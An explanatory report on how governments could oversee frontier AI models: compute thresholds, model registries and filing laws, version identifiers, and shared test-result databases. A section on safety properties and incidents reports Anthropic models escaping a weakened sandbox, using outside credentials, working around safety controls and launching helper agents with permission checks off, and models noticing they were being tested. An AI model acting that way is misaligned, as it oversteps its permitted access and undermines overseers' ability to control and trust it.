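# Overseeing dozens of frontier AI models: registers, comparable tests and shared incident reports

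## How many models there are and what overseeing them involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies in several countries build such models and often replace them within months. A government that wants to oversee them has to know which ones exist, what they can do, how they behave when they could cause harm and what has already gone wrong.

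The number of companies alone makes overseeing AI models a large job. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the European Commission, sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. That count includes only companies that had fallen behind on one duty, and many of them probably make models well short of the frontier. The office sent separate questions about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models.

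### Compute thresholds

"At or near the most capable" is too vague for a law, so legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk" by default, which brings extra duties. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue against the classification, according to the summary on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration later abandoned, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

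Training compute works as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because more compute tends to produce a more capable model and compute is easier to measure than capability or risk. But a fixed legal threshold becomes a worse definition of "frontier" as developers train new models with more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. xAI's Grok-3, released two years later, took about 22 times as much. For its own statistics, Epoch AI therefore counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

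### The forecast and the count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass the fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models for reasons such as heavy citation, wide use, high training cost or a record benchmark score.

Kumar and Manning first projected how much computing power the world would devote to AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis by Dean projected that AI computing would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and running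 models.

The last step spreads the training share over models of different sizes, using a pattern that had held since 2017: models ten times larger receive, as a group, roughly ten times the compute. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, and models within a factor of ten of it absorbed about 90% of all training compute in the database. The forecast fills each size band with randomly drawn models until the band's compute runs out. A great deal depends on how much the single largest model takes. If it uses half of the year's training compute, at most two models of that size can exist; if it uses 5%, there is room for twenty. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5% and 50% and ran the calculation 1,000 times. Their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, were:

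| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals are cumulative, so they include models that nobody uses any more. The number of new models each year is a better guide to an overseer's workload. The medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, or one every eleven days, and about 48 in 2028.

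When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every observed count fell inside its 90% interval. This is limited evidence for the method because they had fitted it to data from those same years. The database also excludes models that never qualify as notable. This lowers the medians, though only slightly for models close to the frontier, and the intervals don't account for it.

They also examined thresholds that move with the largest model to date. A median of about 7 new models a year would fall within half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) of its compute, about 15 within one order of magnitude, and 21 to 22 within one and a half. These medians barely change from 2025 to 2028, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But they are stable largely because the method assumes that compute will be distributed across model sizes, relative to the largest model,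 in the same way every year. Past counts varied more, with between 7 and 19 models a year coming within one order of magnitude of the largest from 2020 to 2023. A moving threshold also releases older models from scrutiny as the frontier advances, which makes sense only if a model's danger depends on its rank among its contemporaries.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar estimate with a different method. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then projected the sizes of other models from their historical spread relative to the largest run. Its median was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for the same date is 24. Both projections use the same database,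 so they are only partly independent.

The latest public count, by Epoch AI, is well out of date, with its newest entries from mid-2025. It lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch believes are below that threshold but cannot rule out. Kumar and Manning's forecast interval for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64 models. The count had therefore reached the bottom of that range with about half the year left, and would be 55 if all the uncertain models were above the threshold. This is consistent with the forecast, but the range is wide enough to fit many outcomes.

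Even the count of 33 is uncertain, because most developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Where it lacks direct information, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but the inferred figure was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. An official count would help. Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

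### What counts as one model

All of these figures depend on what is counted. Epoch AI counts training runs, so its projection includes DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. This keeps the count manageable, but Epoch concedes that some of the variants it leaves out could be important. Kumar and Manning point out that a regulator's count would be higher if the law also covered companies that modify someone else's model, and lower if it left out models available only in other jurisdictions, such as China.

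Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the release's tests, risks and safeguards, covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, with some of those safeguards relaxed, but it also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every enterprise customer.

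This release would be one entry in a list of training runs and two or three in a list of product names. A list of tested versions would be longer still. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Outside evaluators tested different iterations, some with training against harmful behaviour and some without. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, and the version tested was neither of the two released products. Anthropic states which configuration each section of the card evaluates, but it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another.

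The same model can also be run with different settings. Users can often choose how much effort it spends on a request, and testers can give it tools such as web search or withhold them. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has a results table in which the Fable 5.2 column contains scores from Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity and protein design. On the same tests, the column for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, gives its scores without safeguards. On one coding benchmark, the Fable score comes from "Xhigh" effort and the score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from medium effort. In one of the cybersecurity tests, each company's scores are based on different tasks. Anthropic labels all of these differences, but a reader who copied the numbers without the labels would be comparing scores obtained in quite different ways.

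Sometimes a different model answers than the one the user chose. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request, an older model usually replies instead. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles biology requests. Anyone investigating a harmful answer attributed to Fable 5.2 has to find out which model wrote it.

It is sensible to count systems with identical weights as one model. But interpreting a test result or an incident report requires more detail, because safeguards, reasoning effort and tools also affect what happens. Epoch AI partly addresses this by recording the model, the exact version and the display name in separate columns, so the "Pro" version of GPT-5.2 has its own identifier under the parent model.

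The entries go out of date quickly, whatever the unit. GPT-4 led Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to Epoch's figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4, at just over three months. Some of these changes may be too small for the index to measure reliably, since its scores have margins of error. Still, an evaluation that takes three months will often describe a model that others have already overtaken.

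### Three tasks for an overseer

Overseeing these models involves tracking their capabilities, comparing their safety properties and aggregating incident reports. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not its developer wants it to, such as finding security flaws in software. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the flaws in an Anthropic test built from 1,829 that others had already published. Anthropic gives 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier. Tracking capabilities means keeping such results current and comparable for every model that matters.

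A safety property is how a model or its safeguards behave where harm is possible. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, capability rose while unsafe behaviour fell, so an overseer has to record the two separately. However, the 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The test also covers only Anthropic's models, so it can't show how they compare with OpenAI's or Google's.

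An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The boundary is less clear in practice, and some definitions, including legal ones, use one word for both. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic calls this a low-severity incident but describes no resulting harm, so under the narrower definition it would be a near miss at most. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic also found the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still be almost 100 in every million. Someone has to decide whether to count each case as an incident or treat them together as a safety property with a measured rate. Aggregating incidents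 requires settling such questions the same way for every developer, then matching each report to the right model and configuration.

Overseers rely for these tasks partly on what developers declare about their models, in registers where these exist and in their own documents. Tests measure capabilities and safety properties, and outside graders rate how well developers manage risk. Journalists and volunteers collect incidents in public databases, developers report some events to governments, and investigators reconstruct a few in detail. Each kind of evidence leaves out something that another can supply, so how useful the evidence is overall depends on whether an overseer can connect the different kinds.

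## Registers of models: what developers declare

A government can find out which models exist by requiring developers to report them to a model registry, a central list that records the same kinds of facts about each model and its developer. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, called for a registry four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They objected that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals had. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, developed the idea in detail. Hadfield is an author of both papers, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the second, so the papers are two versions of one proposal rather than independent support for it.

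### How a registry would work

A model enters the registry when it crosses a threshold. Hadfield and colleagues wanted the threshold near or slightly above GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues, writing in September 2024, favoured one just above the best models then available, which would cover the next generation without creating paperwork for existing models. They would have preferred capability tests but judged the available ones inadequate, so they proposed separate thresholds for a model's size, training compute and amount of training data, all of which tend to rise with capability. They also urged caution about models for high-risk fields such as biotechnology, where even a small model could be dangerous.

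The developer would file an entry before releasing the model to the public. Some fields describe how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the compute for training and retraining, the amount and source of the data, the hardware and a high-level description of the architecture. The others cover what the model is for, whether its weights are openly available, how the developer protects them, how it monitors the model after release, and the methods and results of its own tests. Developers already have most of this information. The weights and training data would stay with the developer.

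Under the 2023 proposal, developers would give these details only to the government, which would have to protect trade secrets but could publish other information. The 2024 version also favours confidentiality. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. To save work, they could group related models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones.

McKernon and colleagues would fine a company a percentage of its annual turnover for failing to register a model, but they rely more on its customers, who would have to check that a model is registered before using it. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would remove models from the register for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. Neither proposal requires a model to pass a safety standard. But if customers may use only registered models, removing a model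 from the register would take it off the market, so the register would work partly like a licence.

Hadfield and colleagues expect that most people who comply will mean no harm. They see this as an advantage, because anyone who evades such a light requirement deserves a closer look. But this works only if somebody detects the unregistered model, and outsiders' estimates of training compute are often too rough to prove that a model exceeds the registration threshold.

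Both proposals draw on registries in other industries. A company registers an agent who can accept legal papers, so that it can be sued. Under the EU's REACH regulation, firms that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission records the design, radiation safety and limits on use of products containing nuclear material in a registry. These examples show that registration is an ordinary requirement for risky industries and that a simple quantity can trigger it.

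Precedents from other fields are less reassuring about accuracy. In the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, officials inspect laboratories and run background checks on key staff, so the government doesn't have to take a registrant's word. A registered chemical also remains the same substance, whereas a developer can retrain a model or change its safeguards and keep selling it under the same name.

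### What developers must declare now

Existing duties each cover part of this design. The table lists the main ones in China, the EU, California and New York. A "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates.

| Duty | Who must file | What | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm filing (as of 2024) | Developers of algorithms that generate content or could sway or mobilise the public | Provider's name, field of use, self-assessment | Within 10 days of publication | The regulator, at least |
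| EU: notification | Providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact" capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will | The Commission; the law also requires a public list of models |
| California: transparency report | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Same as New York's report | Before or at release | Everyone |
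| New York: transparency report | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with a link to the state | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessment results | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Everyone |
| New York: disclosure statement | Large developers of such models | Company names, addresses, owners, contacts | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a material change | The state; the law also requires a public list of filers |
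| New York: internal-use summary | Large developers of such models | Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Within 30 days of each quarter's end | The state |

China announced its registry in 2021 and extended it in 2022 and 2023. According to McKernon and colleagues, its main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption. The registry is therefore a poor guide to how capable models are. A weak chatbot with a large audience would need an entry, while a much stronger model that its developer kept in-house might not.

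The EU comes closest to a registry of frontier models. It has two compute thresholds, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, generally counts as general-purpose, but its provider normally has to notify the European Commission only if the model reaches the higher threshold, for systemic risk. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The public list of models with systemic risk is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

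The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq reports that the safety questions in the office's first information requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Companies must answer, and the office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The office had to chase many companies for summaries of their training data, which suggests that many developers will neglect even a basic declaration until asked. But providing those summaries is a separate duty from notifying the Commission of a model, so the number of companies chased doesn't show how many have failed to notify.

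California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use the same thresholds. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* sets out the definitions, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports as identical. Both laws also require reports of serious incidents. New York also requires registration, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, but its law exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

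New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The portal will produce a list of companies rather than models. Under the statute, published in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer must file a statement giving every name under which it does business, its main address, its offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, now or in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. None of the listed fields describes a model, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", which may allow the responsible office to ask for a list of models without a new law.

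A large developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the duty begins, so the fine alone won't worry these companies. The statute also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and that ban could matter far more. It is unclear how the state would enforce it. A spokesperson declined to explain what the state would do about companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The duty to publish the list of filers begins only when the law takes effect, so there are no results to judge yet.

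### Names, versions and aliases

An overseer who collected all these filings would still struggle to match them with one another, or with test results and incident reports. Neither Article 52 of the EU's AI Act nor New York's list of required facts mentions a model identifier. New York requires a company to give all its trading names, which helps an overseer identify the developer, but has no similar requirement for the names of its models.

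In Anthropic's September release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. A regulator might hold a notification about the training run, a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5.1 and an incident report about Fable 5.1. If it matches these records by name, it will treat the two models as unrelated and miss that the weights behind the incident had already shown a dangerous capability in the test. If it merges all records with the same weights, it will attribute the test result to Fable 5.1, the public product, even though that product's safeguards might have prevented the result.

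Medical devices offer a partial model. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of unique device identifiers alongside product names, models and versions, so that it can follow a device through its life. For AI, one number per product would not be enough, because the weights, the configuration and the name can each change separately. An overseer could keep a record of each and link the three:

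| Record | In Anthropic's September release | When a new one is due |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One set | The developer trains the model further |
| Configuration | Fable's safeguards; Mythos's relaxed safeguards | The developer changes the safeguards or default settings |
| Alias | "Fable 5.1", "Mythos 5.1", and "Claude Security", which runs on Mythos | A name starts or stops referring to a configuration |

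Every record needs an identifier that nobody changes or reuses. Aliases need start and end dates, because a developer may update a product without renaming it, and an investigator has to know what the name referred to on the day of an incident. Each set of weights needs a link in its record to the set it was derived from, so that the record for DeepSeek-R1, for example, links to the one for DeepSeek-V3. Test reports and incident reports would then cite the configuration that produced the response, even if the user had chosen another.

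A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would let two organisations confirm that they are referring to the same model weights without exchanging them. Even slight further training produces a completely different hash, so the developer would still have to declare which earlier model the weights came from.

McKernon and colleagues want governments to be able to match incidents to registered models, yet they would let developers maintain information for only the most capable members of a model family. An incident could easily involve a smaller, cheaper member whose entry is out of date. A sensible compromise would be to require identifiers, aliases and parent links for every released version, which are easy to supply, and to require the longer technical entry only for the most capable models.

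### Objections to registries

McKernon and colleagues accept that frequent or detailed filings could slow developers down, discourage compliance and overwhelm the registry's staff. They propose asking for little, using information that developers already have, and letting one country's registration count in another. California and New York have shown that the last idea can work, since a single transparency report should satisfy both. Their rules differ in other ways, and Illinois will add independent audits in 2027. Mondaq notes that the Trump administration wants a federal law instead of differing state rules. For companies with revenue above $500 million, a short form is a minor burden, even though New York also charges them for the cost of running the scheme. The objection applies more strongly to the full 2024 list of fields, especially if a registry later includes smaller firms.

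A registry full of training methods and security arrangements would also attract hackers, and a leak could help rivals or people who want to build a dangerous model. Hadfield and colleagues propose strict security and confidentiality in response. But outside researchers can neither correct a confidential entry nor use it to interpret their own tests. The registry could avoid most of this problem by publishing only part of each entry. For a model already on sale, it could publish the identifiers, names, release dates and parent model, which reveal few secrets, and keep the architecture and security details private.

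Models that are never released are harder for a register to cover. The 2024 proposal requires registration before public deployment, so a company that used a powerful model only in its own laboratories would not have to register it. The EU has a similar gap. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, but the AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

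New York goes further by requiring large developers to register even if they only develop models in the state, and to address the catastrophic risks of internal use in their quarterly summaries. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* argues that the law leaves the gap for unreleased models open, and that the state's new testing centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This understates the value of the summaries, which the state receives whether or not a model is released. But the summaries need not identify each model, and they don't let anyone outside the company test one. A registry could close more of the gap by requiring developers to file a short confidential entry when a training run crosses the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, took this approach by requiring reports on planned and ongoing training.

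Open-weight models are harder to cover with a register because anyone can download and alter them. The RAISE Act counts a developer's fine-tuning and other later changes towards its compute total, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a company can't stay below 10^26 FLOP by splitting its training into stages. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model with that much compute, or intends to. A small team that uses little compute to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model probably falls outside this definition, and without $500 million in revenue it wouldn't have to register anyway.

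A registry could record each original model, and its rules could require companies that offer modified versions to many users to declare which model they modified. An investigator could then trace a widely used derivative, though not one that somebody runs privately. Trying to register every modified copy would fail, and it would fill the registry with thousands of unimportant entries.

Compute thresholds also become outdated. McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no existing model had crossed 10^26 FLOP, but the median forecast is that 24 models will have done so by the end of 2026. Since a basic entry takes little effort, it makes more sense to keep the threshold and reserve the demanding duties for the strongest models than to raise it and drop older models from the list. A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less compute.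 The EU has prepared for this by letting the Commission designate models on other criteria and update those criteria without new legislation. New York and California define a frontier model by compute alone.

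## Shared records of test results

An overseer can use a registry to learn that a model exists and who made it, but needs test results to learn what it can do. Developers, universities, start-ups and government institutes publish many scores in system cards, papers, blog posts and leaderboards (public tables that rank models). Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. But two scores with the same benchmark name may come from quite different tests.

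### Why scores with the same name differ

In a well-known case from 2023, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looked into two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The model scored 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness, two harnesses, or software that gives a model its tasks and scores the result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how much scores depend on the harness. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on nominally identical tests can vary by as much as 20 percentage points.

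Even for a multiple-choice exam, the programmers of a harness have to choose how to word the instructions, how many worked examples to show and what counts as an answer. One harness might prompt the model to write a letter from A to D, while another checks to which of the four full answers the model assigns the highest probability. A model can do well under one rule and badly under the other.

The choice of software matters at least as much for newer models that work as agents. An agent needs a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the findings of published research, which of two Claude models scored higher depended on the scaffold. With Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%.

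The name of a measure can be ambiguous too. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Testers calculate it as e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error over the text and N is the text's length. Some testers count the length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. For OPT-6.7B, an older model, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. The unit also changes how the two models compare, since Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's by tokens and 72% of it by words.

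Results can differ even when testers use the same harness. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three small open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the marks with HELM's official ones, question by question. In three of the 42 comparisons, all on a benchmark about matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its 1,000 questions, so the same ID numbers referred to different questions. On a reasoning benchmark, the official score for one model, Pythia, was zero because its answers began with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. When the researchers ran Pythia with different serving software, it produced real answers and scored low, but above zero. On a test of factual knowledge, about 8% of the marks differed, which is consistent with randomness in how the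 models chose their answers.

### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, a project that Batzner and colleagues launched in February 2026, is a standard format for test results and a public database of them. It runs no tests itself. Each record covers one run and has five blocks of information: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, what the scores were and how to read them, and, optionally, the individual questions and answers.

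The record below is a simplified version of one reproduced in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The American AI company Writer had tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | Unique to this run | Confusing this run with a repeat of the same test |
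| Evaluator | Writer, Inc. (third party) | Taking a developer's own result for an independent one |
| Harness | wasp, version 0.3.0 | Comparing scores from different harnesses, as with LLaMA 65B |
| Model | moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking | Crediting the score to another Kimi model |
| Access | Served with SGLang | Overlooking the effect of serving software, as with Pythia |
| Questions | Copy of GPQA Diamond at "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond" | Assuming that everyone used the same questions |
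| Settings | Temperature and longest permitted answer, if known | Crediting the model with an effect of its settings |
| Result | Accuracy of 0.843, on a scale from 0 to 1, higher is better | Misreading the scale, or mixing up two kinds of perplexity |
| Date of test | 18 April 2026 | Applying the score to a later version with the same name |
| Question-level file | Optional link to every question, answer and mark | Having to trust an average that nobody can check |

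Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The entry for the questions is useful because the standard description of GPQA links to a different copy of the dataset, so readers may want to check whether Writer's copy is complete. The exact score equals 167 correct answers out of 198, which suggests that the copy at least has the right number of questions.

An overseer would need one more field, linking each result to the registry's record of the configuration tested. None of the format's main fields covers the safeguards active during a test, although contributors can add notes. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so without this link, only the model's name would distinguish their results.

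Few people would fill in such a form by hand, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that translate logs from three common harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect) into the format. Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards. A program then checks that each submission has the required fields and the right data types, and warns of likely duplicates, before a maintainer reviews it. These checks are much better at catching formatting errors than false results.

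Once the database accepts a record, nobody can change it, because later edits could invalidate studies that relied on it. To fix a typo, a contributor adds a corrected record, and the old and new versions link to each other. A retracted record stays in the database with a warning and a reason. If two sound tests disagree, as HELM and lm-eval-harness did about LLaMA 65B, both results stay and the maintainers don't rule on which is correct. An investigator could use this history to see which results for a model were public on a given date. The rules for corrections are only a proposal so far, since the project had not yet used them in a dispute when it published its paper.

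By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is too high because some models appear under several spellings, such as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The results lean heavily towards older models, because about 71% come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers take time to write. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had by far the most results, and the newest of the 25 most frequently tested models was GPT-5, from August 2025. An overseer could have used the database to study how testing works, but would have learned much less about the models companies were releasing in May 2026.

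Many of the records also omit details of how the test was run. Batzner and colleagues found that, with each of the 31 formats weighted equally, an average of 23% of results included the temperature setting and 27% named the service through which the tester accessed the model. When they weighted every result equally instead, 98% did not name the service.

#### Selective reporting and incentives

The project accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. This could invite selective reporting, since a developer might leave out the settings that made its score look good. Anyone can see a blank field and filter out records that have one, which offers some protection. But the format can't reveal results that nobody submitted, so a developer could run a test ten times, upload only the best run and fill in every field.

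Preventing this would require a commitment before the test. Developers could announce which tests they will run and how (preregistration), or a regulator could require developers to report every result from a fixed list of tests. Evaluation Cards, the companion project of Reuel and colleagues, has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks they examined.

Developers also have little reason to contribute. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good, because everyone needs it but nobody gains enough from it to build it alone. They offer significant contributors co-authorship of papers and point out that sharing results could save money. They estimate that repeating the tests in the database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, and they consider the low figure unrealistic. The estimate excludes agents and reasoning models,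 which cost far more to test. In IBM Research's account, Batzner adds that fuller records could especially benefit small model providers.

These incentives should appeal to academics and small companies. They are weaker for a frontier developer, which can easily afford to repeat a test and may prefer not to reveal how it obtained a flattering score. The database has grown largely through results copied from papers and leaderboards. Copying doesn't need the developers' help, but it can't recover settings they never published. Lawmakers could require developers to disclose these settings by adding a few fields to the transparency reports that California and New York require. This would add little work, since developers already know the settings they used.

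### Evaluation Cards and its audit

Putting results into one format doesn't tell a reader how far to trust them. Evaluation Cards, which an overlapping group of researchers presented in June 2026, combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It replaces the bare name of a benchmark with a path of up to five levels. For the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the path is:

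| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path identifies the test a score comes from, but not how the tester ran the model. Elsewhere in their paper, Reuel and colleagues give GPT-5's MATH-500 score from Artificial Analysis as 98.9%, not 99.4%. Different levels of reasoning effort could explain the gap, but the path doesn't include effort. LLM Stats, another website that collects scores, lists 84.7%.

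The site attaches four signals to the results:

- Reproducibility depends on whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it must also give the harness, the plan that the agent followed and the limits on its run.
- Completeness is the share of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results that contain an entry.
- Provenance covers who reported the score (the developer, an outsider or both) and which risks apply to the benchmark.
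- Comparability depends on whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, either between settings or between organisations.

Readers can see these signals in technical detail or as plain sentences for policymakers. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades. They used the signals to audit 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations.

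| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reports results | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations on the same metric |
| Median completeness | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |

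#### Missing settings

Most of the reproducibility problem comes from two fields, maximum answer length, which is missing from 95.6% of the combinations, and temperature, which is missing from 93.9%. For agents, the plan and the limits are always missing. Developers' own reports are the least complete. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

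Much of the data comes from leaderboards and papers, so the database can lack information that the developer published elsewhere, such as a temperature stated only in a system card. A record with both basic fields can still be impossible to reproduce. The signal doesn't cover the hardware, the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or the reasoning effort, which can change a current model's score considerably. The 96.5% therefore shows how rarely the shared record is enough to repeat a test, but it doesn't show how many tests are impossible to repeat.

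#### Results from one party

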